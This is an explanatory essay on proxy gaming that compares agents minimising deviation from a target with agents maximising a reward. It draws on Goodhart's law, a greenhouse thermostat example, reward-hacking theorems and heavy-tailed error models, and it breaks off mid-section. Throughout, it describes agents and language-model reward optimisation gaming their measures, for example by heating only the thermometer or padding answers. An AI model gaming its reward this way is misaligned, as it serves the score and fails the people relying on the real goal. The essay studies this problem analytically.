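# Proxy gaming when an agent minimises deviation from a target and when it maximises a reward

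## Proxies, targets and Goodhart's law

Proxy gaming is behaviour that scores well on a measure without serving the measure's purpose. A school that drills its pupils in exam technique and teaches them little else is gaming its exam results. Machine-learning researchers also call this specification gaming or reward hacking, and they have studied it mostly in agents told to maximise a number. Other agents are given a target, and overshooting it counts against them just as undershooting does. A thermostat, for example, holds a room at a chosen temperature, and a central bank aims for a stated rate of inflation. An agent with a target might have less reason to game its measure, since it can reach a perfect score and gains nothing by going further.

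The proxy, written U, is the measured quantity that decides the agent's score. The true objective, written V, is what the designer wants, and the proxy tracks it imperfectly. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth describes three ways a proxy can fall short. It may cover only some of the features that matter, as a step count covers only part of health. It may cover all of them but combine them with too simple a formula, such as an unweighted sum used because nobody knows the right weights. Or it may measure something else that people use because they believe it correlates with what they care about.

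### A greenhouse with two controllers

A greenhouse has one thermometer and a controller that works the heaters, vents and blinds. The grower wants a healthy crop (V) but cannot give the controller a number for crop health, so the grower tells it to keep the thermometer's reading (U) at 20 °C. The grower of an identical greenhouse noticed during a cold spring that the plants grew faster on every warmer day, and therefore told the controller there to make the reading as high as possible.

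In symbols, the two objectives are:

- maximise E[U]
- minimise E[(U − t)²], with t = 20

E stands for the expected value, the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The letter t is the target, the value the agent has to match; engineers call it a set point when the agent must hold it over time. An agent with the objective on the first line is a reward maximiser: at every level, more of the proxy is better. An agent with the objective on the second line is a deviation minimiser. (It also maximises something, namely −(U − t)², so the two names refer only to what each agent does with U.)

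The two formulas rank the same readings differently. For the deviation minimiser, 17 °C and 23 °C are equally bad, each with a penalty of 9. The reward maximiser ranks 60 °C highest, followed by 23 °C, 20 °C and 17 °C. The expected squared penalty also increases when the reading fluctuates. If the reading is 18 °C half the time and 22 °C the other half, it averages exactly 20 °C, but the expected penalty is 4.

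The thermometer reading is an imperfect proxy for the state of the crop. Sunlight on the casing or a draught from a vent can make the reading differ from the temperature of the air around the plants. Even a perfect measurement of air temperature leaves out water, light and humidity. For convenience, V can stand for the air temperature itself when only the instrument's error matters.

Both controllers can exploit a difference between the thermometer reading and the air temperature elsewhere in the house. Suppose one heater sits right under the thermometer. The maximiser gains by running it at full power, whatever happens to the far beds. The 20 °C controller can run the same heater gently, just enough to bring the reading to 20 °C. On a mild day, this scores the same as warming the whole house, so its formula gives it no reason to prefer either method. On a night so cold that the heaters cannot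 warm the whole house to 20 °C, heating only the area around the thermometer scores strictly better than trying to warm the whole house. A finite target therefore does not rule out gaming.

### Goodhart's law began with a quantity to be steered

The best-known statement about failing proxies comes from British monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, an economist, joined the Bank of England in 1968. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the Bank asked him to find out whether the demand for money, meaning how much money people and firms would hold, could be predicted from incomes and interest rates. His estimates, published in 1970, suggested a fairly stable relationship for both narrow money (M1) and broad money (M3). M3 includes interest-bearing deposits and was the Bank's preferred main gauge.

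The Bank concluded that if the relationship was stable, and people held less money when interest rates rose, it could control the amount of money through interest rates and did not need direct limits on bank lending. It set out the new approach in a consultative document on 14 May 1971, which *Competition and credit control* (2015) describes as a decisive break with the earlier controls.

The relationship then failed in 1972 and 1973, when broad money grew much faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. In *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s* (2011), the historian Duncan Needham describes the Bank's equations as "spectacularly wrong" in 1972. Critics blamed lax policy for this, but Goodhart puts much of it down to the reform, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits. They bid so hard that some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and redepositing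 it, which increased broad money without any matching growth in the economy. Meanwhile, the equation for M1 continued to work. Goodhart saw the same pattern in most developed countries, where the measure that broke down worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart turned that observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. He reprinted the paper in a collection as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). In its usual form, the footnote states that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

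The original case involved a target in a loose sense. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reference entry in Goodhart's own voice that a central-banking blog reposted, describes the money measures as targets that central banks adopted as a way to control inflation, and places the worst breakdowns among the "chosen targets". It also quotes a remark attributed to Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." But Britain had no published monetary target at the time. *The 1981 Budget*, a chapter of monetary history, dates the announcement of an M3 target to July 1976, a year after the footnote. Another chapter, *The long road to 1981*, warns against reading the government's credit limits of 1969 and 1970 as a target for the money supply. In 1972 the Bank had a quantity it wanted to keep in line with the economy, neither too high nor too low,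 which makes the case much more like the 20 °C controller than the maximiser.

In the first case of Goodhart's law, the regularity collapsed although nobody at the Bank was trying to create as much money as possible. This matters because people often take the law to be about maximising. But the case proves less about deviation minimisers than it might seem to, because the commercial banks and their borrowers broke the relationship, and they were seeking profit and had no target for M3. The episode supports the view that a moderate target offers little protection when other people in the system are maximising something of their own. It doesn't settle whether the holder of the target will game it. On that question, Goodhart only remarks in the reposted entry that authorities that have set a target often feel an incentive to show that they have met it, and may overlook manipulation by those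 they regulate to claim success. That is plausible, but he offers no data for it, and he describes the law itself as a throwaway line based on limited observation.

### How the wording changed

The best-known version of the law came later. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing on audit in British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (online 2009), reworded it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, she argued that the more everybody expects students to get an upper-second degree, the less an examiner can learn from it about the difference between them.

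The two wordings make different claims. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities that someone observed without intervening and then tried to use for control. Strathern's is about whether a single measure remains informative. Her "target" is also broader than t, because it includes both a grade that students must reach and a score that they should push as high as they can.

Research on AI is mostly concerned with the effects of pushing on a proxy. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) quote both wordings of the law and then study agents that maximise a proxy reward in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. They built small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, and drew a true reward for each at random. They then blended in a second random reward to make a series of proxies increasingly far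 from the true one, optimised each proxy with increasing pressure, and tracked the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell. That percentage is a poor guide to real systems, because it depends on how the experimenters sampled their worlds and rewards. But the experiments show that a maximiser need not end up doing harm, even with a wrong proxy, and any comparison with deviation minimisers should start from that result.

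### Four kinds of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. It sorts these cases into four types.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error that raises the score, so the option with the best score is on average worse than its score suggests. If the maximiser tries a thousand heater settings, the highest reading is probably due in part to sunlight on the thermometer.

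In *extremal* Goodhart, extreme values of the proxy may occur only in conditions where the relationship observed earlier no longer holds. For example, plants grew faster on warmer days during a cold spring, but they die at 60 °C.

In causal Goodhart, an action changes the proxy without advancing the goal, even if the two had always moved together before. The heater under the thermometer, for example, raises the reading but leaves the far beds cold.

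In the *adversarial* form of Goodhart's law, another agent with its own goals exploits somebody's reliance on the proxy. For example, a night worker's bonus depends on a thermometer reading, so the worker tapes a hand warmer to the thermometer and goes home.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that the scheme's adversarial type is too broad to be of much use and that its regressional type does not feel like part of the original law. The second objection seems historically right. Measurement noise exists before anyone tries to control anything, whereas the British money equation failed after a change of regime, with banks and borrowers pursuing their own interests. Under the scheme, that failure is mostly adversarial and partly causal. But an engineer choosing between two objectives still needs to know about noise.

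Manheim and Garrabrant model selection with a threshold c, admitting every state of the world in which the metric is at least c, so the selection pressure is only upwards. In their simple model of regressional failure, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, and the goal falls further short of the metric as c rises. A deviation minimiser instead favours states in which the metric is close to its target, t. That target may lie in the middle of the range, where readings are common and can occur without a large error.

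A target also weakens the extremal type of Goodhart's law somewhat. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, observes that typical outputs avoid extremal failure and that optimising too hard leads away from what is typical. A target of 20 °C makes the thermometer reading typical, but not necessarily the rest of the greenhouse. The thermometer can show 20 °C all night if it sits in one warm corner while there is frost everywhere else, which is a very unusual state for a greenhouse.

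With the causal type, having a target instead of a reward to maximise makes less difference, and perhaps none. Manheim and Garrabrant model metric manipulation, one of their causal cases, as the regulator setting the metric "to a specific value" while leaving everything else unchanged. This describes a deviation minimiser at least as well as a maximiser. If the bonus is for a reading of 20 °C, the worker with the hand warmer can still game it by using a weaker one.

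Causal failure can also occur in language models. Designers often train them against a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a case in which long answers tend to be better only because informative answers tend to be long. The reward model may then learn to favour length, and selecting for high scores produces longer answers of no higher quality. If the goal were a score of 7 instead of the highest possible score, the answers would presumably stop growing at some point, but padding would still be one way to reach 7. The paper expected no adversarial failure in its own results, on the grounds that the 2022 models involved were too weak to carry out such strategies, and it warned that its findings might no longer hold once models could.

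A target removes some incentives to game the proxy, but not all of them. The 20 °C controller has no reason to overheat the plants, whereas the maximiser does, but on a freezing night both gain from the heater under the thermometer. A target also creates incentives of its own. On a hot afternoon, with the vents already wide open and the reading at 31 °C, the deviation minimiser would score better if something cooled the thermometer or if the stored target changed from 20 to 31 °C. The maximiser would gain nothing from either change.

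## When minimising a deviation is the same as maximising a reward

Described as a maximiser, the 20 °C controller has the reward

r = −(U − t)²

When the reward is the negative of the penalty, the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the smallest expected penalty also has the largest expected reward. The same holds for any other penalty, such as the plain distance between U and t. The agent optimises equally hard under either description.

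A deviation minimiser also behaves like a reward maximiser if its target is at or beyond the limit of what it can reach, at least when the penalty is plain distance. Suppose the heaters cannot push the reading U above 60 °C. The distance from a target of 60 °C is then always 60 − U, so minimising its expected value leads to the same choices as maximising the expected reading. The same is true of a target of 80 °C.

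### What the shape changes

If both agents optimise, the difference between them must come from the shape of the reward. Three features matter, and an objective can have some without the others. The table assumes that the agent can reach t.

| Reward | Best value at a chosen level? | Penalty for excess? | Gains shrink near the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | No | No | No |
| U, capped at t | Yes | No | No |
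| Minus the distance from t | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minus the squared distance from t | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With the squared penalty and a target of 20 °C, warming the thermometer from 15 to 16 °C gains 9 points. Warming it from 19 to 20 °C gains 1 point, and continuing to 21 °C loses that point. Under the reward U, every degree is worth 1 point.

Shrinking gains matter once actions are penalised. If each degree of heating carries a penalty of 2 points, the controller will heat from 18 to 19 °C, which gains 3 points, but not from 19 to 20 °C, which gains only 1. Likewise, a gaming trick that adds one degree to the reading gains 1 point at 19 °C and 19 points at 10 °C, so a small penalty or risk may stop the controller from using the trick when the reading is near the target but not when it is far below.

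### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

Biologists studied agents with set points long before computer scientists did. Animals keep their temperature, blood sugar and other internal variables near particular values, which is called homeostasis. Older theories explained behaviour as correcting deviations from those values. Reinforcement learning instead assumes that an animal seeks reward, without explaining what makes something rewarding.

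Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, connected the two. They treat the animal's internal state, H, as a point with one coordinate for each regulated variable. The drive, D, is the distance of that point from the set point, and the reward for an action is the reduction in drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

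If a single variable has a set point of 20 and the drive is its distance from that point, moving from 15 to 18 reduces the drive from 5 to 2 and earns a reward of 3. Moving from 18 to 23 increases the drive from 2 to 3 and earns a reward of −1. The model therefore predicts that the value of a meal rises with its size up to a point and then falls, and that a large enough meal has negative value.

This reward is different from −(U − t)², because it pays for improvement and pays nothing for staying at the set point. An agent might then do well by wandering off and collecting the reward for coming back. Whether that pays depends on discounting, which means multiplying a reward that arrives n steps in the future by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. Consider two routes from a drive of 3 to the set point:

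| Drive along the route | Rewards | Total at γ = 0.9 | Total at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 1 → 0 | 2, then 1 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 3 → 10 → 0 | −7, then 10 | 2.0 | 3 |

Without discounting, the agent is indifferent between going almost straight to the set point and making a dangerous detour. With discounting, it prefers the direct route, because the loss comes early and the compensation late. Keramati and Gutkin prove that for every route that ends at the set point,

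discounted rewards = starting drive − (1 − γ) × discounted drives

where the discounted drives are the drives after each step, weighted in the same way as the rewards. The agent cannot change its starting drive. So if γ is below 1, the route with the most reward is the one with the least deviation.

In this model the internal state stays still unless the agent acts, so an agent could reach the set point once and then do nothing for ever. Real bodies use up food and lose heat. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, let the state drift continuously and prove a matching lemma. Write d(s) for the drive at time s, counting from now, and let the reward be the rate at which the drive falls, −d′(s). The agent's total discounted reward, W, and total discounted deviation, L, are

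W = ∫ γˢ · (−d′(s)) ds and L = ∫ γˢ · d(s) ds

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. Integrating W by parts gives two terms. One is −γˢ · d(s), taken between zero and infinity. It vanishes at infinity, because γˢ shrinks to nothing while the drive stays within fixed limits, and this leaves the current drive, d(0). The other term is ln(γ) times L. Hence

W = d(0) + ln(γ) · L

The current drive is the same whatever the agent does next, and ln(γ) is negative for any γ between 0 and 1. The policies that maximise W are therefore exactly those that minimise L. The proof assumes a fixed set point and a world without randomness.

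The agent needs discounting here only because its reward is based on the change in deviation. If it received −d(s) at every moment instead, its total reward would be −L, and no lemma would be necessary. With very weak discounting, an agent learning from noisy experience might easily miss the difference between the two routes in the table, which earn 2.999 and 2.99 at γ = 0.999. Keramati and Gutkin add that their results hold for any form of discounting, but the exact match needs the exponential form γⁿ. Under hyperbolic discounting, for example, an agent that maximises its rewards still minimises a weighted sum of deviations, but the weights differ from those it applies to the rewards.

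Both proofs concern deviation added up over time, so a deviation minimiser that plans ahead may leave its set point on purpose. Keramati and Gutkin model an older experiment in which animals received a cue before each injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, which suggests they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent with the drive-reduction reward learned the same response.

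Seeking reward is equivalent to staying healthy, as Keramati and Gutkin point out, only if the animal's estimate of what food will do to its body is unbiased. They suggest that animals seek out saccharin, which is sweet but contains no calories, because they judge food largely by taste and smell. Taste is then a proxy for nourishment, the true objective. The model represents food that is too tasty by adding a bonus T to the reward for eating it. With a squared drive and portions of size K, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). A simulated agent with access to such food settled above its original set point. This result follows from the assumed bonus, so it is not independent evidence about overeating, but it shows how a biased proxy can lead an agent that minimises deviation to hold the wrong level.

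### Hackable and unhackable proxies

If a deviation minimiser is a reward maximiser with an unusual reward, general theorems about proxy rewards may apply to it. The most basic ones come from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J(π) for the total discounted reward that a policy π earns on average. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies that they rank in strictly opposite orders:

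J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, the two reward functions are unhackable, and a higher score on the proxy never comes with a lower score on the true reward. In one of their examples, a person values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A cleaning robot's reward is unhackable if the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, but hackable if it earns a point for the attic alone, because a clean attic then scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

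The greenhouse example shows that −(U − t)² can be hackable. On a night too cold to heat the whole greenhouse to 20 °C, the controller has three policies. The survival figures are illustrative.

| Policy | Reading | Score if t = 20 | Score if t = 17 | Crop that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the whole house evenly | 17 °C | −9 | 0 | 90% |
| Run only the heater under the thermometer, gently | 20 °C | 0 | −9 | 40% |
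| Run only that heater, at full power | 35 °C | −225 | −324 | 10% |

With a target of 20 °C, the controller prefers gentle local heating to even heating, although even heating saves more than twice as much of the crop. The proxy is therefore hackable. A controller that maximises the reading does worse, because it reverses the correct order of all three policies, while the controller with a target ranks two of the three pairs correctly. Both proxies still count as hackable, because the definition requires only one reversed pair.

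With a target of 17 °C, the scores rank the three policies correctly, and the proxy is unhackable as long as these are the only options. It becomes hackable again if the controller can also choose between them at random. Heating evenly with a probability of 95% and running the local heater at full power with a probability of 5% saves 86% of the crop on average, for an expected score of −16.2. Gentle local heating saves only 40% but scores higher, at −9.

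This is an instance of a general theorem. Skalse and colleagues prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the set of available policies contains an open set, two unhackable reward functions must rank all the policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. Roughly, a set of policies contains an open set if it includes a policy whose action probabilities can all change slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set. The set of all stationary policies, which choose actions according to the current state alone, meets this condition. So do the set of policies within some small margin of the best proxy score and the set of nearly deterministic policies, which means the theorem still applies after policies that score badly on the proxy or act very randomly are ruled out.

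The proof uses the fact that J is linear. A reward function gives a number to each combination of state and action, and J is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by how often the policy visits that combination, with later visits discounted. If two linear functions do not rise in exactly the same direction, moving in some direction raises one and lowers the other. A proxy therefore has to get the relative sizes of the gaps between policies right, as well as their order. Measured by deviation from a 17 °C target, full power falls 36 times as far short of even heating as gentle local heating does, but the ratio is only 1.6 for surviving crop.

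This argument holds whether the reward keeps rising with U or peaks at t, so the theorem covers target-shaped rewards. Skalse and colleagues illustrate it with a bell-shaped true reward and a step-function proxy, which form a hackable pair. The definition of hackability is symmetric, so the two functions could swap roles. The proxy would then peak at one temperature, while the grower would care only about staying on the right side of a threshold.

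The theorem applies only to objectives that are a sum of rewards earned at each step, so some targets fall outside it. A target for the average temperature over a whole day is not such a sum unless the state includes a running average. A penalty for how far an agent's whole distribution of outputs diverges from a target distribution is not such a sum either.

The theorem is also less restrictive when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. But the theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, so the squared distance from a convenient target may not be one.

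*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the argument from wrong rewards to wrong predictions. An agent that plans with an imperfect model of the world may prefer one policy when another is actually better, and this is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. The homeostatic agent that Laurencon and colleagues simulated had to learn how its own body responds to its actions, so it could in principle choose badly even with a perfect measure of its drive.

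Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. A reversed pair may involve policies that no training process would find. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy.

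Under this definition, a target can affect whether a proxy is hackable. Suppose the grower's previous controller saved 20% of the crop on such nights, and both scores correlated with survival while it was running. The controller with a target of 20 °C saves 40% and the maximiser saves 10%, so only the maximiser's proxy is hackable. This seems a better test for comparing the two kinds of agent, because it depends on the result of optimisation rather than on whether the proxy ranks any two policies in the wrong order.

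### Does a peaked reward escape the catastrophe result?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask what happens when a very capable agent optimises a proxy that contains limited information about what its designer wants. They compare a robot that acts at random, which will probably fall over and do little harm, with a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal and may rearrange the world to achieve it. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two robots' levels of performance.

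Their main theorem gives the minimum information that a proxy must carry about the true reward if the agent's expected performance is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments. D is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It grows as the threshold rises above what the agent would achieve by optimising an uninformed reward. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the uninformed level (including a small allowance for its variability) is 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The factor 1/p arises because any one good outcome may be impossible, so the proxy has to rank a long list of alternatives correctly.

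The theorem allows the proxy to be almost any function of outcomes, as long as it has a highest-ranked outcome, a second-highest and so on, with ties allowed. A reward that peaks at t meets this condition if the sensor reads in fixed steps, as a digital thermometer does. With a target of 20.0 °C, outcomes with that reading rank first, and those at 19.9 and 20.1 °C tie for second. The condition fails, though only on a technicality, if readings can be infinitely fine, because there is then no second-smallest deviation. The plain reward U meets the condition less easily, because it has no highest-ranked outcome unless something limits the reading.

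A target also contains very little information. Choosing one of a thousand possible readings takes about 10 bits, and choosing what to measure adds more, but hardly millions. Under the theorem's conditions, a very capable agent with a single temperature target would therefore fall below the threshold, just as a maximiser would.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent of one another and of which outcomes the agent can bring about. Knowing that today's greenhouse is good would then be no evidence about a greenhouse that differs from it by one leaf. The assumption rules out one of the main reasons for choosing a moderate target, which is the hope that situations similar to familiar ones will be about as good.

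Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping outcomes so that rewards are equal within a group and independent between groups. Then p is the chance of reaching a whole group. If one group contains every greenhouse in ordinary working order, and the agent can nearly always reach it, p is close to 1 and the minimum falls to a few bits. Meeting that minimum doesn't guarantee safety, but the theorem no longer rules safety out. They argue that grouping would help little for a coding agent that runs an energy grid, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. Which case is more typical is an empirical question that the theorem cannot settle.

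How an agent breaks ties matters more when it aims for a target than when it maximises a reward, since many outcomes can share a reading of exactly 20.0 °C. In the model, the agent takes the first tied option on a list that is fixed in advance and unrelated to the designer's wishes. The theorem does not cover an agent that breaks ties in favour of ordinary behaviour. It also does not cover an agent trained to imitate a person's actions, because it applies only to rewards that depend on outcomes.

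Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a proxy with very little information can improve on uninformed behaviour if a penalty keeps the agent's choice of policies close enough to the uninformed ones. A finite target caps the score but does not restrict the choice of policies, so the agent can still search every available policy for one that reaches the cap.

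## How much measurement error a target picks up, and how much a maximum does

When an agent selects by a proxy, the amount of measurement error it picks up depends on the score it is looking for. Suppose the grower has tried many heating schedules for one night each. Let V be how good a schedule really is, X the error in its reading, and U = V + X the proxy score. The agent can only choose a schedule from the list, so it cannot tamper with the thermometer or find new ways to game the proxy.

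### Normal error

Suppose V and X are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Since the two are interchangeable, each accounts on average for half of any reading:

E[V | U = u] = u/2

The true V of a particular schedule scatters around that average with a standard deviation of 0.71. A reward maximiser picks the highest reading on the list, with these average results:

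| Schedules on the list | Highest U | Its V | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The overestimate grows with the length of the list, although the thermometer is no worse than before.

A deviation minimiser with a target of U = 2 picks the schedule with the reading closest to 2. About two schedules on a list of 100 have a reading within 0.1 of the target, and about 20,000 do on a list of a million. A longer list lets the agent get closer to U = 2, but the schedule it picks still has an average V of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.71, and an average error of 1.

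The maximiser still obtains more V. With a million schedules it gets 3.4, and the deviation minimiser gets 1. The maximiser's score is exaggerated, but the schedule with the highest reading still has the highest expected V. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise note that in their model the expected goal keeps rising with the threshold. So with normally distributed error, a target helps only if the grower does not want more V. If V is a temperature and the ideal is V = 1, the deviation minimiser's squared distance from the ideal averages 0.5, and the maximiser's averages about 6.5 on the longest list.

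*Embedded Agency* calls this regressional kind of failure the easiest to beat, because one can "just use Bayes". Someone who knows that V is on average half the reading can halve every reading before using it. No correction removes the scatter of 0.71, which is presumably the irreducible error that *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* mentions.

The correction matters more to the deviation minimiser than to the maximiser. Halving every reading leaves their order unchanged, so the maximiser picks the same schedule as before and merely has a more realistic idea of it. But a grower who wants V = 2 and sets the target at U = 2 will get V = 1, and should have set it at 4. A constant bias has a similar effect. If the thermometer reads 3 °C too high, the maximiser's choice is the same, while the 20 °C controller keeps the greenhouse at 17 °C. A maximiser needs a measure that puts the options in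 the right order, but a deviation minimiser also needs the right scale. (If some readings are noisier than others, the correction can change the order too, and then both agents need it.)

### When extreme errors are common

Normal errors are hardly ever extreme. A thermometer with a loose connection may be accurate on most nights and wildly wrong on a few. The Cauchy distribution is a standard model of such heavy-tailed error. Its density is

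f(x) = 1/(π(1 + x²))

An error above 10 then occurs about 3% of the time, whereas with standard normal error it practically never does.

To find the average V at a given reading, keep V standard normal, with density φ. The density of the readings is p(u) = ∫ φ(v) f(u − v) dv, and

E[V | U = u] = ∫ v φ(v) f(u − v) dv / p(u)

For the normal density, v φ(v) = −φ′(v). Integrating by parts then turns the numerator into −p′(u), which gives

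E[V | U = u] = −p′(u)/p(u)

The average V is therefore the rate at which the logarithm of p falls at u, whatever the distribution of the error. With normal error, p is proportional to exp(−u²/4), and the formula gives u/2 again. With Cauchy error, p(u) is close to f(u) when u is large, and so close to 1/(πu²). The formula then gives about 2/u. The exact values at smaller readings need numerical integration:

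| Reading | Average V, normal error | Average V, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With Cauchy error, the best reading to aim for is about 2.5, and much higher readings go with a lower average V. The highest reading on a list of 100 schedules is typically around 46, and schedules with that reading have an average V of about 0.06. On a list of 10,000, the highest reading is typically around 4,600, and the average V is about 0.0006. A maximiser therefore does worse on average the longer the list it searches, while an agent with a target of 2.5 still averages 0.75. At a reading of 2.5, however, V has a standard deviation of about 1, and roughly a quarter of the schedules with that reading are worse than the average schedule.

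The most likely way to get a reading of 10 depends on whether the error X is normal or Cauchy. With normal error, V = 5 with X = 5 is far more likely than V = 0 with X = 10, because large normal values become improbable so quickly. With Cauchy error, V = 0 with X = 10 is more likely, because an error that large is much more common than a V of 5.

The result depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to V's. If both are Cauchy, they are again interchangeable, so the average V is still u/2. But at a reading of 100, V is equally likely to be close to 100 or close to 0. If V is heavy-tailed, as trading profits are, and the error is normal, nearly all of a very high reading comes from V, and an agent with a moderate target forgoes most of that value.

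El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw the same distinction in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). They find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the error is normally distributed. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top values of the proxy.

### Raising a pass mark

An agent might accept any option whose reading is at or above a threshold c, instead of picking the highest. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two theorems about what happens to V as c rises in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper mostly about KL penalties in language-model training. They suggest that the set-up could describe a satisficer that chooses at random among acceptable actions. Both theorems assume that V and X are independent.

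Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error. V must have a finite mean. The error must be subexponential, which roughly means that when two errors add up to something very large, one of them is nearly always responsible for almost all of it. And the tail of V must be sufficiently thinner than that of the error: for some p > 1, cᵖ · Pr(V > c)/Pr(X > c) must tend to zero. Then, as c increases without limit,

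E[V | U ≥ c] → E[V]

In the limit, the agent does no better than if it had picked an option without looking at the proxy.

The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges. Very low values are rare and would need an even larger error X to pass the threshold c. Ordinary values are all almost equally likely to pass, because the tail of the error is so flat, so selecting for sums above c leaves their distribution nearly unchanged. Intermediate values would pass only if V and X were both fairly large, which is much less likely than one huge error. Values near or above c are too rare to matter, because V has a thinner tail than X.

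Theorem 6 covers errors with very light tails. It requires that Pr(X > c + 1)/Pr(X > c) tend to zero as c grows, so that an error above c becomes ever less likely to exceed c + 1. Normal error meets this condition. If V also has a finite mean and no upper limit, E[V | U > c] grows without bound.

Some error distributions fall between the cases the two theorems cover. Suppose V is standard normal and the chance of an error above x is e⁻ˣ for positive x, so that each extra unit of error is e times less likely. The average V at high readings then levels off at 1. Once it has, the average V is about the same whether the agent aims for a high target or maximises the reading.

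The theorems are about the limit, and a designer who sets a moderate pass mark needs the values before it. For a standard normal V, adding up the earlier formula over all readings above c gives

E[V | U ≥ c] = p(c)/Pr(U ≥ c)

With Cauchy error, a satisficer with a pass mark of 2.5 gets an average V of 0.44, while a deviation minimiser that aims for exactly 2.5 gets 0.75. The satisficer accepts extremely high readings, which the deviation minimiser rejects because it is penalised for excess. With normal error the satisficer does better, getting 1.53 to the deviation minimiser's 1.25, so a penalty for overshooting is useful only if high readings are suspect.

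Kwa and colleagues also simulated a maximiser that takes the highest U out of N options, with N between 1 and 65,536. They gave V a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions a standard deviation of 1, so most of the variation in U usually came from V. With normal error, V kept rising with N. In five of six combinations with moderately heavy-tailed errors, V rose at first and began to fall when N was around 100 or 1,000. In the sixth, it peaked much later. With a Lévy distribution, whose tail is even heavier than the Cauchy's, V never rose clearly above zero. If errors are only moderately heavy-tailed, then, a maximiser may do well with a short list of options, but searching a longer one risks lowering V.

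Kwa and colleagues looked for such errors in two reward models for language models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's rewards on random text looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's rewards on text written by a chatbot. The larger model's rewards on random text were ambiguous. This evidence is indirect because the experimenters could see U but not X. Both models are also much smaller than current ones. The experimenters could not search every possible text, so they may have missed rare extreme rewards.

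### Errors that depend on the true objective

If rewards have light tails, the independent model predicts that harder optimisation should keep improving V, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that it can make answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and quality are not independent.

An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how much this matters. Let V be standard normal. If V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a variance of 4. Otherwise there is no error. The proxy is right on average at every value of V, and all the tails are light. But only mediocre options have noise, so nearly all the very high readings come from them. Kwa and colleagues say the average V tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because the mediocre options with V close to 1 need the least error to reach a high reading. They are still right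 that raising the threshold does not keep improving V.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence in two worked cases. In the first, V and X are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance k. For a high threshold m,

E[V | U > m] ≈ m · (a + k)/(a + b + 2k)

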